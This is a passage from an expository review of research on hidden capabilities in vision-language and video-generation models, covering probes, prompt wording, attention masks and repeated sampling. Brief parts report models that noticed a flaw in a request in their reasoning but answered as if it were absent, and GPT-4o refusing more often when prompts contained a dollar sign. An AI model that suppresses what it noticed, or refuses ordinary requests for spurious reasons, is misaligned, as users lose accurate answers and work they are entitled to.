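The difference was greater with drawings. On familiar shapes such as stars and circles, the same model scored above 99% with or without written reasoning. On random squiggles, it scored 57.1% when it answered immediately and 37.7% when it reasoned first, although its vectors gave the right match 86.1% of the time. Without names for the squiggles, the model described them inaccurately and then relied on those descriptions.

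Shahgir and colleagues also used the logit lens, a technique that translates an internal vector into the word it would produce if it were in the last layer. For a star, the words were unrelated at first, then became "triangle", "pointed" and finally "star" in later layers. The squiggles produced no such distinct labels.

Named and unnamed points may differ in other ways, since a pedal may be easier to see than a joint. To test whether names themselves matter, the team taught models arbitrary names for the squiggles, and the models became substantially better at matching the squiggles. This is good evidence that names matter, although the training also gave the models practice with squiggles.

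Fine-tuning the models directly on the matching task worked even better, and the logit lens showed fewer signs of names in these models than in the ones that had learned names. Shahgir and colleagues describe this fine-tuning as both teaching and eliciting direct visual comparison. The higher score alone does not show whether the models learned a new ability or began using one they already had.

### Angles and counts

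A model can also fail when it has to turn a visual quantity into a number. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, showed VLMs pictures of two flat surfaces meeting at an angle, like the pages of an open book. Random dots covered both surfaces, and the only clue to their slant was how the dots changed in size and shape. Whatever the slant, models kept giving the same few answers, most often 0° or 45° in either direction. Neither more detailed prompts nor four worked examples helped.

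The vectors entering the language model contained much better information about slant. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on 2,000 pictures and tested it on 400 others, where its $R^2$ was 0.83 to 0.89 across three models. In one of these, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same kind of probe recovered almost nothing when applied before the encoder's first layer, so the result depended on the encoder's processing.

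Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B reduced its average error from 48.3° to 4.7° and increased the number of different answers it gave to the 400 test pictures from 3 to 171. Its answers still clustered around particular values. Zhang and colleagues speculate that ordinary language training contributes to the problem, because it treats a number as a string of symbols and does not directly reward numerically close answers.

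Researchers found a similar gap in three-dimensional counting. They showed models two opposite views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asked how many blocks there were of each colour. Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for 3.0% of the objects. A probe that used the vectors entering the language model, and could focus on selected parts of the image, did so for 65.0%. The researchers also compared simpler probes with ones trained on shuffled labels, but that control cannot show whether a probe learned to count from its training examples. The probe that scored 65.0% probably did learn some of the counting that way, because its score was still rising as the training set grew from 200 to 800 objects.

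Fine-tuning only the language model on 800 objects raised its own score to 68.6%, but it still did not reliably use the counts it could now produce to answer a related question. When the researchers asked it which colours were most common, it was right only 35.0% of the time from the pictures, compared with 74.2% when they gave it its own counts as text.

### When a probe finds too little

Chandhok and colleagues found one task on which the encoders themselves did badly, which was deciding whether one object in a simple computer-generated scene was above, below, to the left or to the right of another. Probes on the encoders scored only 47% to 51%, where chance was 25%. They concluded that the encoders lose much of the information about spatial arrangement. One possible reason is that only 0.2% of the examples in LAION-2B, a training set for encoders of this kind, concern spatial relations.

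If that is right, the model lacks the information it needs, and no change to the prompt will recover what the encoder has discarded. But LLaVA-1.5's written answers were correct 63% of the time in its smaller version and 74% in its larger one, while its language model alone, without the picture, scored 25.6%. The extra information must have come through the encoder, so the probe missed some of it. Chandhok and colleagues averaged all of a picture's vectors into one before probing, which discards much of the information about where each vector came from. The encoders may well represent how objects are arranged less clearly than what they are, but these probes probably exaggerate the difference.

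The choice of probe can greatly affect the results, as the coloured blocks show. Probes trained on averaged vectors from 100 objects recovered the full list of counts for at most 3.5% of objects. A probe that could focus on selected parts of the image, trained on 800 objects, scored 61.7% with Qwen3.5-27B's encoder.

A language model can also make up for some weaknesses in an encoder, so it is not always the weaker component. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports an experiment on three VLMs that disabled parts of their attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on others. When the visual vectors contained less information about their surroundings, the language model could largely recover the lost performance.

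### Testing whether the model can use the information

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, and the model's later layers may be unable to use it. To find out whether they can, researchers have to change something and see whether the model's answer changes. Chandhok and colleagues did not pair their probes with such a test, but Fu and colleagues did make such a change by fine-tuning, as did Shahgir and colleagues by introducing new names. Both methods involve training, so they do not show whether the model could already use the information.

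Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, developed an intervention that requires no training. They first recorded how much attention the language model gave to each part of a picture. Its deeper layers concentrated on the area containing the answer, even when the model answered wrongly. This does not prove that the model read the area correctly, because it could attend to a line of print and still misread it.

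The team therefore turned the attention into a mask. They used about 100 annotated pictures to choose the layers that best located the relevant area, then smoothed those layers' attention into a map. For each new question, they darkened every pixel according to the map:

$$\hat{I} = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e\big)\,I$$

Here $I$ is the original pixel, $e$ is the attention at that point, and $\alpha$ was 0.5, so areas without attention became half as bright. The model then answered the question again with the darkened picture. Across eight models and four sets of questions about text in images, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 points. Just telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed it by less than one point.

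A version of LLaVA-NeXT had the largest gain, 11.1 points. For technical reasons, however, Liu and colleagues made the masks for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 from the attention of a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, so this gain is not evidence of what LLaVA-NeXT had located for itself. The four Qwen and Gemma models used masks from their own model families and gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points, which is better evidence that models can locate information and then fail to use it. The effect is modest. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 73.4% to 78.4%, which removed about a fifth of its errors.

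Researchers have tested this more precisely by studying failures to recall facts. To say which city the Eiffel Tower is in from a photograph, a model must identify the tower and then recall where it stands. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues call this a two-hop problem in *Too Late to Recall*. They compared 14 VLMs with the language models each was built from and found that 11 of the VLMs were worse at recalling facts. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, likewise found that models recalled about half as much when they had to rely on a picture of something instead of its name.

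Venhoff and colleagues explain this by how early each model represents the thing in question. The original language model forms a vector for that thing, which certain layers then use to look up facts about it. In the better VLMs, the vector formed early enough for those layers to use, but in the VLMs that had become much worse, it formed only after them.

To test the explanation, the researchers used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. They took the vector that the original language model formed for the named thing and put it into the VLM. Performance recovered, so the VLM could still recall the fact once it had the right vector. Because the patch supplied the identity of the thing in the picture, this result does not show that the VLM could have identified the thing alone. Asking the model to reason in writing also recovered performance,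 without supplying the identity. A likely reason is that once the model has written "Eiffel Tower", the name passes through all the layers, including the early ones.

Other interventions show that models do use some of the vectors researchers find. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language* (2026) identifies vectors for visual concepts and describes a manipulation that makes a model treat a red flower as blue. Particular errors also occurred more often when the vectors for different concepts overlapped more, but this is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence about what causes the errors.

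Zhang and colleagues looked inside the language model for the cause of its fixed answers about slant, but did not find it. They disabled attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer, one at a time. They tried all 576 heads in one model and 784 in another, and none of these changes made the answers follow the slant smoothly. Several heads together may produce the fixed answers, or the language model may have no working way to turn the visual vectors into a number. If it has no such way, the probe found information that the model could not use without further training.

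Researchers can also read answers directly from attention heads. Chancharik Mitra and colleagues developed a method that takes a few labelled examples of each category and finds the heads whose outputs best separate them. Each chosen head then votes for the category whose examples most resemble a new picture. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the differences between categories come from the model's own processing. But like a probe, the method needs labelled examples to interpret those differences. The result therefore counts as a capability only within a budget that includes access to the model's internals and some labelled data, and it does not show that the model could state the same answer in words.

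### Larger and closed models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Chandhok and colleagues left out GPT-4V and Gemini because they could not read those models' internal vectors. The companies that develop frontier models can run such probes themselves, but outsiders see only the models' answers.

Results from open models show no clear trend with size. In the Qwen3-VL family, the gap between internal vectors and written answers on unnamed points shrank from 18.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter model to 13.7 in the 8-billion-parameter one, and the gap on named points shrank from 11.3 to 3.3. In the InternVL3.5 family, however, the gap on named points grew from 10.0 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 13.0 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 models with up to 124 billion parameters and found that three had not become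 worse at recalling facts, so this loss is not inevitable in a VLM.

Frontier models show some of the same failures in their answers. The test with coloured blocks included four of them, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and twelve open models. The best score for complete lists of counts was 7.2%, compared with 93.3% for people. Newer models may do better. The closed models' low scores cannot show whether the counts were missing from their visual vectors or whether a probe could have recovered them, as in Qwen3.5-27B.

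Outsiders can still use interventions that work through a model's ordinary inputs. They can ask for written reasoning, which restored factual recall in Venhoff and colleagues' experiments. They could also make an attention mask with an open model and send the darkened picture to a closed one, much as Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL's masks on LLaVA-NeXT. A higher score would show that the closed model could do more with the picture than its first answers suggested, but not that its own attention had been on the right part of the picture.

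## Same model, same question, different wording or format

Anyone can reword or reformat a question, even without access to the model's internal vectors. If the model then does better, it matters whether the new version gave away part of the answer. A correct caption for a picture adds information, but a request to think before answering or a description the model writes itself does not.

### Sixty-one ways to ask for a letter

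In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) gave ten vision-language models the same multiple-choice questions with 61 different sets of instructions. The questions came from MMStar (single images), MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) and MVBench (videos). The plainest instruction asked for the letter of the right option. Others asked for step-by-step reasoning, contained spelling mistakes, threatened a penalty for errors or offered a tip. None contained real information about the answers, although a few claimed a particular letter was likely to be correct.

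On MMMU-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 52.7% when told to respond with only the letter, and 66.2% when told to put the letter on the last line of its response. The second instruction doesn't mention reasoning, but it allows the model to reason before answering. With 1,730 questions, chance typically moves a score by about one point, which is too little to explain the 13.5-point difference.

The table gives scores on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, leaving out one prompt that asked the models to be careless.

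| Model | Plainest instruction | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 51.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3% | 52.7% | 65.9% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3% | 52.9% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 45.8% | 35.4% | 46.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43.1% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 36.6% | 19.4% | 38.1% |

For the open models, the plainest instruction scored close to the best one, but for GPT-4o it scored 14.5 points lower than the best. Wording can therefore change which model looks better. InternVL2.5-38B leads GPT-4o by 5.8 points with the plainest instruction but trails it by 8.1 when each model gets its best one. Luck slightly inflates the highest of 61 scores, but not by nearly enough to explain this reversal.

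Most of the difference comes from step-by-step reasoning prompts, which raised the two proprietary models by about 10 points and gave the open ones no noticeable gain. Ismithdeen and colleagues think this is because proprietary developers train their models more heavily to follow instructions. They did not test this by training a model both ways, but it fits what happened when a prompt asked the models to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details. LLaVA-OneVision-7B still scored 43.1%, whereas GPT-4o fell to 39.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 18.3%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so Gemini must have recognised some of the right answers and avoided them, unless many of its replies were marked wrong for lacking a valid letter.

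Some of the lowest scores have little to do with vision. On MMStar, InternVL2.5-1B lost 21.3 points when the prompt asked it to play a seasoned politician, because it often copied the placeholder "LETTER" from the instructions instead of choosing a letter. Molmo-7B lost 20.5 points when the prompt ended in a string of As, which it repeated. GPT-4o refused to answer more often when the instructions contained a dollar sign, so the researchers removed the sign from its prompts and left any remaining refusals out of its score. Had they kept the sign and marked refusals as wrong, GPT-4o would have scored lower for a reason unrelated to the images.

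### Requests with something wrong in them

Ordinary requests often don't make clear what the model should look for, as multiple-choice tests do. In *Hidden in Plain Sight: Reasoning in Underspecified and Misspecified Scenarios for Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Yan, Li and colleagues gave models requests that looked normal but did not fit the picture. Some asked about an object that was not there. Others could refer to several objects, such as an instruction to put away "the computer" when the desk held more than one. A third group relied on web pages that contradicted themselves, such as a task to find out whether a container is free of the chemical BPA. The rest asked for something impossible or dangerous.

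The researchers report using 643 requests, but their category counts add up to 654. They first tested six models. The version Yan and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference covers nine and reaches the same conclusion. A language model judged whether each free-form reply identified the flaw.

| How the request was put | o3 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 31.5% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
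| With advice to put correctness before compliance | 46.3% | 50.6% | 22.8% |
| With permission to ask a question first | 32.8% | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| With an order to ask a question first | 94.6% | 96.3% | 62.9% |
| Direct yes-or-no question about the flaw | 83.5% | 65.1% | 43.0% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 missed more than two thirds of the flaws when given only the task, but found more than four fifths when asked about them directly. This comparison somewhat overstates the hidden ability, because the direct question names the type of flaw and has only two possible answers. Every request in the set was flawed, so the right answer was always "no" to whether a missing object was present and always "yes" to whether a page contradicted itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly for 96.5% of the missing objects but only 3.3% of the contradictions, which looks more like a tendency to answer "no"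 than an ability to see the flaws.

That habit can't explain o3's results, because o3 was right about 96.5% of the missing objects, where the answer was "no", and 97.6% of the ambiguous references, where it was "yes". GPT-4o did nearly as well on both but recognised only 28.7% of the contradictions, slightly fewer than when it was given the task alone.

Telling the models to ask a question gives away less, because it hints that something may be unclear without naming the problem. Even so, almost all of o3's and GPT-4o's questions concerned the hidden flaw. GPT-4o's score of 96.3% means it must have asked about at least nine in ten of the contradictions. But a model can ask about the right subject without having noticed the flaw, and the set had no requests without flaws to show how often the models would raise a problem that did not exist. The true figure for hidden ability is probably somewhat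 below 95%, but far above 35%.

Yan and colleagues argue that compliance suppresses the ability, because models learn to carry out a user's request instead of objecting to it. Their best evidence comes from a prompt that made the models write their reasoning and their answer separately. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 17.7%. In at least 23% of cases, then, the model described the flaw and still answered as if it were not there. Advising the models to put correctness before compliance also raised the scores of both OpenAI models by about 15 points, although the advice contained no information about the picture.

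Suppression explains some of the failures better than others. o3's reasoning and answers differed mainly on contradictions, by 34.9 points, and hardly at all on the other three types. When it was allowed to ask a question, it did so only 13.8% of the time, though 98.9% of those questions were relevant. Often, o3 may not have checked whether the request made sense. In those cases the test still failed to bring out an ability, but o3 was not holding back something it had noticed. The open models' reasoning and answers were almost the same, so they show little sign of suppression.

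The low score is more realistic for users, because someone who doesn't know that a product page contradicts itself has no reason to ask about it.

### Learning a task from pictures

Changes to a prompt can also have a combined effect that testing each one separately would miss. The clearest case is in in-context learning, where a model works out a task from solved examples in its prompt, without further training. *TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles generated from rows of simple shapes. The model sees several rows with their answers and has to work out the rule, such as "name the second shape" or "reverse the row", then apply it to a new row. Each puzzle has two versions, one that lists the shapes by name and one that shows them in a picture. The answers are text in both.

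Across 38 tasks with 16 examples each, six open models scored 12 to 29 points lower with pictures than with names. Xue and colleagues then took five tasks with large gaps and tried three kinds of help on GPT-5.4 and an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The first was an instruction to learn the task from the examples, which did not reveal the rule. The others were the model's built-in thinking mode and a correct caption naming the shapes in every picture. These are the scores with pictures:

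| Help given | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 38.2% |
| Instruction | 73.6% | 34.2% |
| Thinking | 98.6% | 26.6% |
| Instruction and thinking | 99.0% | 61.8% |
| Captions | 74.2% | 61.8% |
| Captions and instruction | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| Captions and thinking | 99.8% | 80.8% |
| All three | 100.0% | 97.0% |

Allowing GPT-5.4 time to think was enough to raise its score by 39 points. Thinking adds no information about the shapes or the rule, so the whole improvement was ability that testing with the standard prompt had missed.

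For Qwen, thinking alone lowered the score and the instruction alone made no clear difference, but the two together raised it by 23.6 points. A tester who tried them one at a time would have dropped both. Even GPT-5.4 had a similar problem when the shapes appeared as names. Thinking alone lowered its score on reversing a row from 100% to 65%, and adding the instruction brought it back to 100%.

The captions account for the last 35 points of Qwen's improvement. They named the shapes in the pictures, so that part of the gain is not evidence that Qwen could have read the shapes itself. A further experiment suggests that it often could not. Xue and colleagues stated the rule outright and showed a single picture, so the models had nothing to infer from examples. With thinking on, GPT-5.4 was right 94.2% of the time and Qwen 56.8%, while both scored 100% when given the shapes' names. Qwen could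 therefore carry out the tasks, but it had trouble getting the shapes from the picture into its reasoning.

Extra pictures can by themselves lower a model's score. With thinking off and the rule stated, GPT-5.4's score fell from 81.0% to 65.8% when the prompt also contained 16 example pictures without answers. Restoring the answers raised it to 93.2%. Xue and colleagues could not tell why the answers helped so much. The answers may partly work as captions, since the answer to a reversal puzzle names every shape in the row.

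These detailed results come from five tasks with 100 questions each and one selection of examples, so differences of a few points mean little. The pictures are also clean rows of familiar shapes, and results may differ for photographs.

### Letting the model write its own caption

A model can also caption a picture for itself. *DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12,000 school questions about chemistry and biology. The model first received the picture and the question, and described the picture without answering. It then answered the question using only that description. The model wrote the description itself, so if it scores higher this way than when it answers directly from the picture, it had extracted more from the picture than its direct answers showed.

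All the open models improved, by 5.6 to 10.5 points in chemistry and 3.7 to 8.6 in biology. InternVL3-78B, for example, rose from 62.4% to 68.9% in chemistry when using its own description of the picture. It reached 74.6% with labels from human annotators, which, unlike its own description, add information. Its description therefore produced about half the gain that the human labels did. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than one point in either subject.

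The two-step method gives the model more time to work, which alone might explain the gain. To check, Kukreja and colleagues asked InternVL3-78B to reason step by step from the picture, and it scored 64.7%. They also ran the two-step method with the picture kept in view during the second step, next to the description, and the model scored 63.6%. Most of the gain appeared only when the picture was removed. The description step was the same in both versions, so if the model had included the answer in its description, it should have benefited with or without the picture.

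Kukreja and colleagues conclude that these models have a weak connection between vision and reasoning, which fits Fu and colleagues' finding that language models often fail to use the visual encoder's output. But describing an image helps only if words can capture the relevant details. A chemist can call a diagram a "benzene ring with a hydroxyl group" and keep what matters, but the models in Shahgir and colleagues' experiments did worse on squiggles after trying to describe them.

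The results need replication. They have no error ranges, and the three closed models, each from a different company, surprisingly all gained exactly 0.8 points in chemistry. The results also show that a model can gain little from descriptions even when its standard score understates what it can do. GPT-5 scored 76.1% in chemistry with its thinking mode, 4.9 points above its direct answers.

### The same words as characters and as a picture

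*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made the reverse change, turning text into an image. It presented each of 1,500 questions both as ordinary text and as a picture of that text. If a question came with a photograph or diagram, the model received that separately in both versions. The wording was identical, so both versions contained the same information that a person would need.

| Model | Question as text | Question as a picture | Drop in points |
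|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 71.9% | 58.2% | 13.7 |

Across more than 30 models, the drop ranged from 0.3 points for MiMo-VL-7B-RL to 31.0 for NEO-9B-SFT. Size clearly doesn't determine the drop, since MiMo, with about 7 billion parameters, dropped less than the InternVL model in the table, which has 241 billion. GPT-5.2 still fell from 83.2% to 70.2% on the 500 questions that had no other picture, so the drop doesn't come only from having to handle two images.

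Part of the cause is difficulty in reading. In preliminary tests on two smaller models, Liu, Feng and colleagues found that 9-point type gave the lowest scores and 32- to 48-point type worked better. A handwriting-style font reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's score on general-knowledge questions from 68.5% to 64.5%. Even with the best type sizes, both models did worse than with text input.

Whether this counts as a hidden ability depends on what the test is for. If it is meant to measure knowledge of biology, putting the questions in pictures understates GPT-5.2's knowledge, because the model answers more of the same questions correctly as text. But the lower score may be accurate if the test is meant to measure how well the model reads and reasons from images. The text version can't reveal a hidden ability to read images because it removes that task. Larger type is a better test of that ability, since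 the model still has to read the image.

### What has changed in newer models

The gain from describing a picture before answering has almost disappeared in the closed models that Kukreja and colleagues tested. Among open models it shrinks slowly with size, from 9.9 points in the smallest InternVL3 model to 6.5 in the largest. Some recent models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, also do only slightly worse when they read a question from a picture, but GPT-5.2 still did much worse.

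Stronger reasoning alone did not ensure that a model would point out flaws in a request. o3 reasons better than GPT-4o and found more flaws when asked about them directly, but it mentioned slightly fewer when given only the task. Yan and colleagues' figures come from models that are now well out of date, so newer ones may point out flaws more readily.

Letting a model reason still improves its scores, sometimes by a very large amount. GPT-4o gained 13.5 points on MMMU-Pro from an instruction that left room for reasoning. GPT-5.4 gained 39 points from its thinking mode on the shape puzzles, a different and narrower test. Testers of newer models may no longer need to find the right phrase, but they can still miss much of what a model can do if they leave thinking off to save time or money.

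## Video generators given problems they were not trained for

A language model can reason in writing before it answers. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that a video generator could do something similar by working through a problem frame by frame, which they call a "chain of frames". To see what this makes possible, they generated 18,384 videos with Google's Veo 2 and its successor, Veo 3. The models had not been explicitly trained to do any of the tasks except removing noise from a picture.

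### What Veo 3 could do

The team gave Veo 3 62 varied tasks, ran each one twelve times and judged the clips themselves. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all twelve clips and made the right ball glow among many others in nine. It coloured a black-and-white photograph properly in only one clip. For other tasks, such as tying a knot and finding a word in a grid of letters, the team reported only failures.

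They also measured performance on seven tasks. For mazes, a program tracked the red circle through each clip and rejected any attempt in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. Given ten attempts at each 5-by-5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes at least once and Veo 2 solved 14%. Google released the two models about three months apart.

Veo 3 was weaker than specialist models at finding the edges of objects. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with outlines drawn by people, its best attempt out of ten averaged 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialist model. Part of the gap arose because Veo 3 traced leaves and tyre profiles that the annotators had left out, and the scoring counted these as mistakes.

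Another task was segmentation, which here meant covering each object in a photograph with a flat colour. On the best frame of ten attempts, the overlap with the correct shapes was 0.74 when the instruction asked for a green background and 0.66 when it asked for a white one. The team suggests that green helped because green screens are common in video.

### Which prompt, and which frame

In the symmetry task, Veo 3 had to complete a pattern on a grid by mirroring its left half. The best and worst prompts asked for the same result in different words. With the best, which told it to reflect the pattern instantly along the central vertical axis without changing the existing cells, Veo 3 solved 17 of 25 random patterns (68%) on the first attempt. With the worst, which asked for a smooth, realistic animation that completes the pattern, it solved one (4%). Even with only 25 patterns, that difference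 is far too large to be luck.

Wiedemer and colleagues scored both the best frame and the last one, since Veo 3 often keeps animating after reaching the answer. They also found ways to make the right frame easier to identify. A tester can ask for something harmless to keep moving, such as a spinning colour wheel, so that the rest of the picture stays still. The tester can also ask for a glowing red dot to appear once the task is complete, then score the frame where it appears.

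Scoring a single frame can also make a model look better than it is. Veo 3 used a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium in eleven of twelve clips, but something passed through the glass in all but one of them. *VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem with 50 tasks in which the steps matter as much as the result. When the whole video was judged instead of only the last frame, the success rate fell from 66% to 30% for Veo 3.1 and from 70% to 24% for OpenAI's Sora 2.

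Even a judgement of the whole video depends on how many frames the judge sees. On a larger set of 309 problems, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 check each clip for both a correct result and valid steps. Veo 3.1 scored 28.2% when GPT-5 saw one frame every two seconds, but 15.4% when it saw two frames per second, because the extra frames showed brief violations. This criticism does not affect Veo 3's maze scores, since the program checked the path for illegal moves, and it matters little for symmetry, where only the finished pattern counts.

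### Ten attempts instead of one

Most of these scores use pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model has a chance $p_i$ of solving task $i$ on each independent attempt, the expected score over $N$ tasks is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt would be expected to score $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, on pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Blind guessing among four options would score even higher, so pass@10 is meaningless for multiple choice. The same problem is less obvious in Veo 3's score of up to 93% at separating the animals in a picture. The test only checked that the number of animals was right, and there were between one and nine, so guessing would have reached 69% over ten attempts.

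In *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, some of the same researchers (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of three buckets a ball would land in after rolling down a set of ramps. On realistic versions of the pictures, the image generator Nano Banana 2 was right 21% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right, was 91%.

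When guessing is unlikely to succeed, how pass@k rises with more attempts shows whether a model's failures are random or systematic. The score would rise quickly if every task were equally hard, but it would stay at 20% if the model always solved a fifth of the tasks and never solved the rest. The last column below gives the results of applying the formula to the single-attempt scores in Li and colleagues' test, assuming equal difficulty.

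| Model | One attempt | Eight attempts | Eight attempts if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 20.3% | 43.2% | 84% |
| Sora 2 | 23.3% | 58.6% | 88% |

Both models gained a lot from extra attempts, so a single attempt understates what they can do. But they gained far less than they would have if their failures were spread evenly across tasks, which means that their chance of success on many tasks was close to zero. *CollabVR* (2026) likewise describes reasoning failures in video models as systematic and argues that more sampling cannot average them out.

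Extra attempts are useful only if somebody can pick out the right one. For a maze this is easy, because a program can check the path without knowing the solution. Ten attempts then simply cost more, about $32 per maze at the $3.20 per video that Geirhos and colleagues used in their calculations.

Checking a prediction about a rolling ball that way requires already knowing where the ball lands. An alternative is to take the most common answer from several attempts. With 20 attempts, this raised Veo 3.1's score on the ball problems from 41.3% to 50.0%, a much smaller gain than one would expect from pass@k.

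Majority voting can even lower a model's score. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 visual analogies, in which it had to change an object in the same way as an example. It did well when the change was in colour or size, but scored below the 33% expected from guessing on reflections and rotations. Its score on these fell further as the majority vote included more attempts. Veo 3 usually reflected or rotated the object, but along the wrong axis. Pass@k would still have risen on these problems, because an extra attempt can never lower it.

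### Are the scores lower bounds?

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that all their scores are lower bounds on what Veo 3 can do, including the scores on tasks it failed. A tester could present the same maze as a black-and-white grid, a video game or an overhead view of a flat, and could ask for the route to be shown as a line, a moving object or a glowing path. The researchers tried only a few of these options.

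Later work by Geirhos and colleagues supports this argument. The team used an image editor to turn the original ball problems, which were line drawings, into photographs of a billiard ball and wooden shelves. They kept every position the same and checked that the new pictures had not made the problems easier. Veo 3.1's score rose from 41.3% to 59.3%, and the score of Omni Flash, a newer Google model, rose from 56.3% to 67.5%. Pictures with depth but unnatural textures made no significant difference for most models, so the gain came from realism rather than depth.

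A further test suggests that realism helps by keeping objects consistent. If objects disappear partway through a clip, the model is no longer solving the original problem. The team asked Veo 3.1 to move red and blue objects along two paths, and people checked whether anything in the scene changed shape, appeared or vanished when it should not have. None of the 100 clips made from an abstract drawing passed, compared with 59% of those made from a fully realistic scene.

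When Veo 3.1 had to deal with three numbers in order, it succeeded 4% of the time with the original picture and prompt. The best of 20 alternative pictures raised this to 76%, and the best of 20 alternative prompts raised it to 86%. A random order would be right about 17% of the time, so neither luck nor picking the best variant can explain the improvement. But scores on a task that involved connecting dots of the same colour stayed low whatever the team tried.

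A score of zero is a lower bound for any model on any task, so calling Veo 3's failures lower bounds gives no reason to think it could succeed. The twelve-clip results depend on the researchers' judgement of what counted as success. A stricter rule can reduce eleven successes to one, as in the walnut example.

The language model that rewrites the instructions also makes it unclear which model is responsible for the scores. It may have helped even with mazes and symmetry, which a language model could not reliably solve alone. The safest reading is that the scores are lower bounds on what Google's whole service can do.

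### A more sceptical study

A month after the Veo 3 study, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, reached the less favourable conclusion that video models were not yet reliable at reasoning without help from other systems. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 problems in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, charts and medical images. Each model made six videos per problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each video from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45.

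Much of the disagreement is over what counts as success. Guo and colleagues averaged the scores of all six videos, so a problem solved once in six attempts would get a low mark. Wiedemer and colleagues would take that one success as a sign of ability, even though a model can have an ability in this sense and still be unreliable. MME-CoF also used one carefully written prompt per problem, and the symmetry results show how much a different prompt might have changed the scores.

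The marks are hard to interpret as a measure of reasoning because three of the five criteria concern smoothness, stability and focus. An early version of the Chinese generator Kling had the highest mark for stability, 2.43, and almost the lowest possible mark for following instructions, 0.01. Every model averaged below 0.6 for following instructions, which is worse than the overall scores suggest.

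The study's detailed examples are more useful than its averages. Veo 3 could follow a short route with few branches, but almost always failed on long routes with many turns. It could fold or rotate a simple shape once, but produced misaligned or self-intersecting structures when the task took several steps. Guo and colleagues infer that the model imitates patterns and has not learned general principles. The failures are consistent with that explanation, but they could also occur if the model had learned such principles and failed to keep the scene consistent while generating the video.

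### Newer models and stricter tests

Tests from 2026 have tried to separate these explanations. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) replaced the AI judge with programs that check positions, paths and rules on 100 kinds of task. People scored 0.974 out of 1, Sora 2 scored 0.546 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.480. But the pictures were deliberately simple and abstract, and Geirhos and colleagues' results suggest that such pictures would lower the models' scores.

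*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using realistic pictures, and still found large shortcomings. Each video's score combined progress towards the goal with how well the video followed the rules along the way. Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, did best with 51.0 out of 100, while Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. These scores partly reflect the choice of tasks, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model solved and at least one failed in a trial.

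In their most informative experiment, He and colleagues put the full solution into the prompt. This should have fixed most failures if the models' only difficulty were working out what to do, but it helped only some models, and only a little. He and colleagues note that some movements are hard to describe in words, so the prompts may not have conveyed everything. Still, the result suggests that much of the difficulty is in carrying out a solution, which better prompts can do little to fix.

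The team also studied how four open models reach a solution as they remove noise from a video. They decoded the unfinished video at several stages and compared the solutions it showed. Between any two stages, fewer than 1% of solutions changed from wrong to right, while up to 25% changed from one wrong solution to another. The models mostly settled on a solution early and then refined its appearance. This may be why starting again from new noise helps more than one might expect, since each attempt produces a new early solution.

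Fine-tuning raises scores much further. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite*, training an open generator, Wan2.2, on 500,000 example videos raised its score from 0.371 to 0.685 overall, and from 0.329 to 0.610 on kinds of task that were not in the training data. The paper's examples suggest that the model mainly became better at leaving alone the parts of a scene that should not change. It could have learned this from the new videos, so the improvement on unfamiliar tasks is not clear evidence that training brought out an ability the model already had. *OpenCoF* (2026) also reports considerable gains for Wan2.2 after training on about 17,000 videos.

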